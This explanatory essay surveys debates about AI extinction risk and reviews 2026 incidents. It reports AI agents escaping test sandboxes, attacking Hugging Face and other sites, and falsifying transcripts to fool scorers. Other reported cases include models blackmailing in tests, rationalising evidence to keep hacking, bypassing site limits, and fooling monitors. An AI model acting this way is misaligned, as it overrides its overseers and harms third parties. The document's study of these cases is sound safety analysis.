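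Even if AI ability rises smoothly, some system would be the first that could overpower people, and the question is how much people could learn from the slightly weaker one before it. If behaviour changes as gradually as ability, they could learn a great deal. But a hostile system that understood its position would have reason to behave well while it expected to lose and to stop once it expected to win, so its behaviour could change suddenly even though its abilities had not. It would have to judge its chances correctly, though. A system that overrated itself would act too early and fail, and people would learn something from the failure. The argument that people get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe therefore doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, but it does assume that systems will be hostile, patient and good at hiding their hostility. Researchers can look for signs of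 these traits in weaker systems.

Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI systems could also speed up alignment research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI can help researchers look inside models, but say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They think a system clever enough to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus calls this last claim rather bold. He accepts that today's chatbots make things up, but finds it hard to rule out that systems in the near future will be clever enough to have useful ideas and well behaved enough not to kill anyone. The disagreement depends on whether checking a solution is much easier than finding one. It usually is for a mathematical proof, but there may be no way to test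 a claim about how a system will behave once nobody can stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, and they compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In their book's story, a system called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic from a biological laboratory and takes over the world. Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government regulates it. He thinks better security at the company and the laboratory might have stopped it, and that other AI systems might have opposed it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those other systems to side with one another. Their argument here assumes that the defenders are incompetent or that competence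 would not help, and neither is certain.

### Is control impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy's claim covers future methods as well as present ones. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys literally, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. If it uses a little judgement, it waits for a safe place. If it uses more, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. If it decides everything itself, it takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. As the car's judgement replaces the passenger's, the ride becomes safer but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that no point along this range gives people both complete control and complete safety.

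Yampolskiy also argues that no machine can carry out every possible order, because an AI ordered to disobey would disobey by obeying and obey by disobeying. The same is true of a human servant, and our survival doesn't depend on having a system that can follow self-contradictory instructions. His car example is a better argument. A good taxi driver works somewhere in the middle of the range, and most passengers are content with that because they can complain or get out. They would have reason to worry only if they could neither check the driver's judgement nor overrule it. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would put people in that position, so the question is again whether anyone could build one that people can correct.

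Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a mathematical proof instead. They considered a safety program that would examine any AI, work out whether running it would harm people, and block it if so. They showed that no such program can exist, by linking it to the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

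1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, Harm(*P*, *x*), that always says correctly whether running program *P* on input *x* will harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation *T* with input *I*. Write a new program *Q* that runs *T* on *I* and, when *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. *Q* harms people if *T* finishes, and never does so if *T* runs for ever.
4. Asking the checker about *Q* therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. The checker could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

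The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. Their proof makes no use of superintelligence and would apply just as well to a ten-line program that could do one harmful thing. The computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning in the 1980s to show that no program can detect every computer virus, but antivirus software is still useful.

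A checker can avoid undecidability by approving a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and blocking everything else. It will block some harmless programs, but it will never approve a harmful one, provided that its definition of harm is right. Engineers can then design programs that are easy to prove things about. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They succeeded because they wrote the code with the proof in mind and kept it short, at about 8,700 lines. Undecidability did not stop them because it only rules out a method that works for every program, and they needed a proof for just one.

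Nobody has come close to proving that a frontier model is safe. Its behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of weights that no one designed to be checked, and "harms people" is much harder to define than the correct behaviour of an operating system. A proof about the software also does not cover everything that might happen once the system acts in the world. These obstacles are serious and may last a long time, but they are reasons to think the task is difficult, not impossible. They support MIRI's view, that people do not yet know how to make a superintelligence safe, more than Yampolskiy's view that people never could.

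### Does the argument need a single narrow goal?

Yudkowsky answered Amodei's single-goal objection by saying that power is as useful for a hundred goals as for one. But the content of the goals matters too. Suppose a system chooses the plan that best satisfies its many motives overall. Seizing power might serve ninety-nine of them a little, but the system could still reject it if the hundredth is a strong aversion to overruling people. Yudkowsky's hundred goals are dangerous if none of them is such an aversion.

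Amodei thinks models pick up their motives from human writing, which is full of objections to murder and tyranny but also contains plenty of ambition. The dispute is over whether training gives the restraining motives enough weight, and whether a system keeps them when it becomes far more capable or starts to revise itself. Mowshowitz expects them to be lost, but nobody has shown whether they would be.

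### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett and colleagues' essay makes a fuller version of Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that predictions of extinction cannot be disproved. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but that a theory about how training shapes goals should make testable predictions about the systems that exist now. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that people would often catch today's AIs plotting against them. This rarely if ever happens, even though millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training.

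Yudkowsky and Soares say that such friendliness is weak evidence. Companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever was going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anybody. Many motives could explain why a colleague brings home-made biscuits to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but such a plan is implausible without specific evidence of it.

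The comparison is unfair in one respect. People have long experience of colleagues, nearly all of whom are not poisoners, and they share a nature with them. No one has similar experience of superintelligences. Yet Barnett and colleagues have found a real inconsistency. In their book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by current models, from blackmail in tests to encouraging users' delusions, and say that these are just what their theory predicts. The rules of probability do not let them count only the bad behaviour. If *H* is the theory and *E* is some observation, then

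P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*).

The present probability of the theory is an average of what it would be after seeing *E* and after not seeing it, so if misbehaviour would raise it, an absence of misbehaviour must lower it. Yudkowsky himself explained this in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The two effects can differ in size. If nearly every theory predicts that a chatbot trained to be pleasant will be pleasant, its pleasantness is very weak evidence. But if blackmail is strong evidence for the theory, pleasantness must be at least slight evidence against it.

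Barnett and colleagues also think the six examples suggest that models have picked up human drives rather than alien ones, since antisemitism, flattery and cheating are familiar human failings. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it is less reassuring about safety, because humans with enough power have done terrible things.

Some readers answered that it was a mistake to demand evidence. One commenter said the case about future systems has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This defends the structure of the argument, but the conclusion is still only as reliable as the premises. The theory as a whole may be impossible to test before it is too late, but researchers can already measure several of its premises about neural networks,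 such as how often training produces the wrong goal and how persistently systems pursue it. Barnett and colleagues are right that its authors have been slow to say which results would change their minds.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence and dominance

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs, but stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". His main example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes everything, including human bodies, to make paperclips.

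Pinker has long argued that these stories confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. Humans have both cleverness and a taste for power because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. An engineer building a machine has no reason to include the taste for power. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he made the same criticism of the paperclip story in 2026.

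Most doomers accept the first half of this. Their "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They do not think that cleverness brings a love of power, and as Clark notes, instrumental convergence requires only competence directed at a goal, not a desire for domination. A system could seize control of power stations the way a builder clears an anthill, with no interest in ruling the ants. Pinker's point therefore refutes a cruder argument than the one doomers make, but it does shift attention to where goals come from. If developers can choose a machine's goals, Pinker is right that they need not choose dangerous ones. The first two steps of the technical case cast doubt on whether developers can choose them.

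Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own argument doesn't depend on such a scale. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans. He accepts that the improvement must level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that just short of the human level.

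Alexander supports this with Pinker's record. In 2022 the two joined a debate over whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted they would. GPT-4 added them correctly, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家. Alexander also cites studies in which animals that are better at one mental task tend to be better at others, as people do. He finds the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

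Alexander's case is much stronger than Pinker's on whether machines will surpass people. His evidence is less relevant to Pinker's other point, that even a very clever system must find things out by experiment. Developing a new weapon requires a laboratory, even though mathematics does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would get round this by running simulations, extracting everything it could from existing data and designing its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up the work enormously, but doubts that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for a system only moderately cleverer than people.

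In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the argument at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, gives the world cures and prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people are in its way. The story combines all four steps of the technical case and shows how much depends on the AI's patience. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

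*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, describes a more practical disagreement about AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, but Alexander expects people to hand control of the supply to the machines.

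## What do today's systems show about making AI safe?

Developers have become better at getting AI models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and several alignment researchers now think ordinary research can solve alignment for models of the current kind. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still study, stop and retrain, and researchers disagree about how much it shows about a superintelligence.

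### Measured improvements

Anthropic's blackmail tests allow the clearest comparison between older and newer models. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a test in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, played an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails showed that the firm would soon replace the assistant and that its chief technology officer was having an affair. In 2025, models in such scenarios resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this, and thinks the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation.

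That is real progress on a behaviour developers already knew about. Anthropic has since described other kinds of misconduct by AI agents, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

Companies also report their own test results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8% on a test of reckless actions, compared with 25% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement was smaller when testers wrote the beginning of the model's response to see whether it would continue bad behavior. In that test, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

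Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) makes a broader claim, that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. One sign is that they comply better with the written specifications of how they should behave. As the title admits, the graphs illustrate the blogger's intuitions and do not plot data. The blogger also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for what is now at stake, and simple arithmetic explains how both can be true:

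expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average damage per failure

Cutting the failure rate from 25% to 0.8% reduces it roughly thirtyfold. But if companies then give the model ten times as many tasks, and each failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm stays about the same.

### Reading models' internal workings

A model can behave well in a test for the wrong reasons, so some researchers study the patterns of activity inside it, a field called interpretability. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the company's first to report safety tests that used interpretability tools. Anthropic's interpretability team later examined an unreleased version of the model and found a pattern it labelled "desperation". According to Blockport, the pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely.

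This matters for the argument that nobody can look at billions of weights and tell what a model will do. Researchers still can't do that in general, but they can sometimes find a signal that goes with a particular kind of bad behaviour. They found this one in a laboratory scenario where they already knew what the model had done. Using the same methods to discover something unexpected is harder.

### Researchers who now call the problem tractable

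Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both changes of mind and the reasons researchers gave for their optimism.

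One reason is that models learn from human writing. In the 2010s, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Language models pick up a working grasp of ideas like "helpful" and "harmless" before anyone starts to align them. Another reason, which Barnett and colleagues gave, is that models improve gradually enough for developers to find and fix faults.

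Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, worried that reinforcement learning might produce agents that deceive people to get what they want. Companies increasingly use this method, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Models from 2024 and 2025 did cheat on programming tests and lie a good deal. But in January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

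Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, also thinks well of current models, and wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most of them were "pretty well aligned". He expects the difficulty to come when people have to oversee systems smarter than themselves, which no one has had to do yet. Leike similarly told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode".

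Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Leike made these judgements before the events of July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires an AI agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. To learn what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

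Instead, hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. The transcripts include the "chain of thought", the text a model writes for itself while it works.

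The trouble began with tasks that had no proper solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate that this was true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software service. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

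The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret codes. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each code. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. They gained control of some servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not make this check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

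Many agents wrote that what they were doing was unauthorised or unethical, and then did it anyway. OpenAI quotes one that stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

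OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the repair happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise the board existed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By the time OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, agents had also taken control of one of its own research clusters. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models the next day.

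The company then locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models of similar ability use tools in training or tests. It called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from.

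The incident supports some parts of the theoretical case for doom better than others. OpenAI found that sophisticated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. This is the familiar failure where a reward only roughly matches what the trainers wanted. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which looks a lot like instrumental convergence.

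Self-preservation played a much smaller part. Wijk and colleagues found agents volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task, because the results would help the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the critics' prediction that people would rarely catch AIs plotting against them, but Hugging Face still suffered the damage.

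The investigators could not determine whether the agents would have done something worse. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover more severe harms, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and in September it reported a fourth case, from January. An outside contractor had built all the tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

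At first Anthropic treated these cases mainly as operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Critics attacked this explanation. One of them, Nathan Calvin, objected to a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents resulted from the faulty setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

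By September Anthropic had changed its view. It had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently. Its main concern was Claude Mythos 5, which had published harmful software in a public library that programmers install from, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. In the reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

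The other models behaved differently. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew the company it was attacking was real but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't. A model that responds to a clear statement of the rules is easier to correct than one that explains away the evidence.

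Anthropic also investigated the training. More than 10% of the reinforcement learning exercises it used had faults, such as broken tasks or loopholes that let a model score well by cheating, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report on the company's August findings. When researchers trained a model on 80 exercises with loopholes, it tried in simulations to escape its sandbox, attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. It had shown no comparable behavior before this training.

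Optimists hope for results like this, because a developer who knows that faulty exercises cause bad behaviour can fix the exercises. But faulty exercises may not be the whole explanation. In its September assessment, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

### Unintended actions on real websites

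On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another set of cases, which were much less serious but involved a wider range of models and situations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of them, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one case, Mythos Preview, the model with the 0.8% failure rate, hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. In others, models submitted real government forms or obtained public data without paying the fee.

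In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page did not describe a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody acted on it. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

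Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old transcripts, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and notified the agencies involved. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to tell affected parties about such incidents.

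Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal, and the published cases don't contradict this. But the cases weaken one reassuring explanation of the summer's break-ins, that models do such things only when a company tells them to hack something and switches off their safeguards. Search Engine Journal notes that in one of the October cases, an Anthropic researcher was just using Mythos 5 for work. A state agency's dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and the model used one to query a database without paying.

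### How often this happens

Serious incidents are very rare as a share of everything that models do. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found only the four break-ins it already knew about, or about one in 120 million. METR (2026) reported in a security update that an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during its many tests. Small rule breaches are more common. In internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, according to the summary of its system card, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million.

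These figures mix two different things:

P(incident) = P(the model gets an opportunity) × P(it takes the opportunity)

Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack anything. To estimate how often Claude acts harmfully when it has the opportunity, Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. So the break-ins were rare mainly because the opportunity was rare. Alignment training seems to have cut the rate of harmful action by more than half, but 30% would be alarming if the models behaved the same way outside a simulation.

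The number of known incidents is also a minimum. Anthropic's first search missed the January case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters reported it. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with sites run by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

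### Do the incidents undermine the optimists' case?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the break-ins were mostly failures of containment, and that the security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. The companies' own tests partly support this. OpenAI found that its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also calculated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

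Optimists can add that the process worked as they said it would. People could recover from the incidents, and developers learned from them. Newer models already do better on the tests that the incidents inspired.

Others who examined the incidents were less reassured. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and suggests that it might be the last one people get. OpenAI's figures also come from tests that it designed after the event. Its alarm system did not cover the tests in July, and a company can only switch on a safeguard where it realises one is needed.

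Cotra's remark is a prediction, and the evidence from July can't confirm it. More incidents did come to light afterwards, but she is concerned about agents that hide well enough to leave no trace, whereas the agents in July kept their plans on a message board and wrote down their reasoning.

### What can they show about more capable systems?

Optimists hope to reach superintelligence by small steps, with each generation of aligned models helping people to align the next. Garriga-Alonso set out this plan in a comment on Hubinger's post. It resembles a proof by induction. If the present model is aligned, and an aligned model can always supervise one slightly more capable than itself, then every later model will be aligned too. To support the second premise, he cited an experiment in which people with limited knowledge, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model. He also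 cited probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which had caught deception in models that researchers had trained to deceive.

Hubinger replied that this was indeed the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working, but he worried that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing, because progress is exponential. Another commenter, who had worked on an index of AI abilities, answered that whether the gap grows depends on the units. Suppose successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. The gap grows when measured in hours, from one to two to four, but it stays constant when measured as a ratio, because each model can complete tasks twice as long as the last one could.

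The choice between them depends on how supervision works. If a supervisor can split an eight-hour task into two four-hour halves and check each one, each doubling of task length is a step of the same size, and the plan looks feasible. If the danger is in how the halves fit together, checking them separately could miss it. Hubinger doubts that people can always divide up the job of overseeing a system smarter than they are.

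The induction also has to hold over many steps. If each generation has probability *q* of being aligned, and nobody repairs failures, the chance that all *n* generations are aligned is *q*ⁿ. Over twenty generations, that chance is about 82% if *q* is 99%, and about 36% if *q* is 95%. Garriga-Alonso expects people to notice and repair failures, since they will have plenty of time to examine each model with the help of the one before. Hubinger fears that a misaligned model would hide the failure. Even a model that couldn't take over the world could quietly sabotage safety experiments or pass on its own goals if it helped design its successor.

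The incidents offer some early, mixed evidence about AI supervising AI. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its break-ins. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Wijk and colleagues had so many transcripts to read that they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators found no sign of lying but were not confident they would have caught it.

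Pessimists have another reason to distrust good test results. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and may behave differently when they do. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, reports the company's warning that a model could perform badly on purpose to improve its chances of release or to escape closer monitoring. Researchers are also finding it harder to follow models' reasoning. Tests in which models behave better are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, though they are still some evidence unless the models recognise nearly all of them.

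Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, the stage at which Hubinger's worry about sabotage would begin to matter.

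Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist on the Hugging Face investigation, holds a view between the two camps. He told Transformer that methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Researchers could test part of this now by having an old model such as Claude 3 Opus supervise a much newer one, as Garriga-Alonso suggested in the same discussion, though he thought a proper test would probably have to wait for models that surpass people.

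## Can several imperfect safeguards add up to enough?

Nobody has a method that would reliably make a superintelligence safe, but we need not depend on a single method. When engineers cannot make any one safeguard perfect, they install several, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. They call this defence in depth, and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices that a danger gets through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this can help. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in 10 billion, provided their failures are unrelated.

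### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this idea to humanity as a whole. The case for doom, as these three philosophers state it, has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

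- Technical plateau: AI stops improving because the science is too hard.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. It need not be kind, since indifference would be enough.
- Oversight: some powerful AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

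The three consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so their definition of doom is narrower than that of writers who include any permanent loss of control.

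Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is a product:

P(destruction) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄

Here *f*₁ is the chance that there is no technical plateau, *f*₂ the chance that no ban holds if there is no technical plateau, *f*₃ the chance that alignment fails if there is no technical plateau and no ban holds, and *f*₄ the chance that oversight fails if the other three safeguards have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this calculation to working out a castaway's chance of rescue when either of two companies might send a boat. The castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not.

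They work through several imaginary forecasters, whose chances of success for each story, given that the earlier ones have failed, are as follows:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
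| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These percentages are illustrative, but they show how quickly disagreements multiply. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so estimates an overall risk 6,561 times as high.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that someone who gives AI a 20% chance of becoming extremely powerful can get the risk below 5% only by putting the chance that alignment or oversight works above 75%, which they consider a strong view. But if alignment has an even chance of working, and oversight has an even chance when alignment fails, the chance that at least one works is already 75%. A person can therefore be quite unsure about both and still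 arrive at a 5% risk. Getting the risk down to 0.1% would require a 99.5% chance that at least one works, which is much harder to justify.

### When safeguards fail together

The formula is correct however the layers are related, because each factor is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. People go wrong when they instead use the chance that each layer would fail on its own. If four layers each work half the time, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always fail together.

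Even a small shared weakness can matter more than everything else. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, treats the case of two barriers. Let *c* be the chance that a single cause defeats both, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ the chances that each fails for reasons of its own. Then

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. A 0.1% chance of an event that disables both raises this to about 0.11%, eleven times as high, and improving either safeguard would then hardly help. Something like this happened at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, when one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

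Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques by comparing them against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as models learning early in training to feign good behaviour. The three cheapest techniques, in which people rate a model's answers, another AI rates them, or a weaker model trains a stronger one, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models wrongly applied what they learned in alignment training to new situations, as the coin-collecting agent did. So a company that uses the three cheap techniques together may have little more protection than if it used only one.

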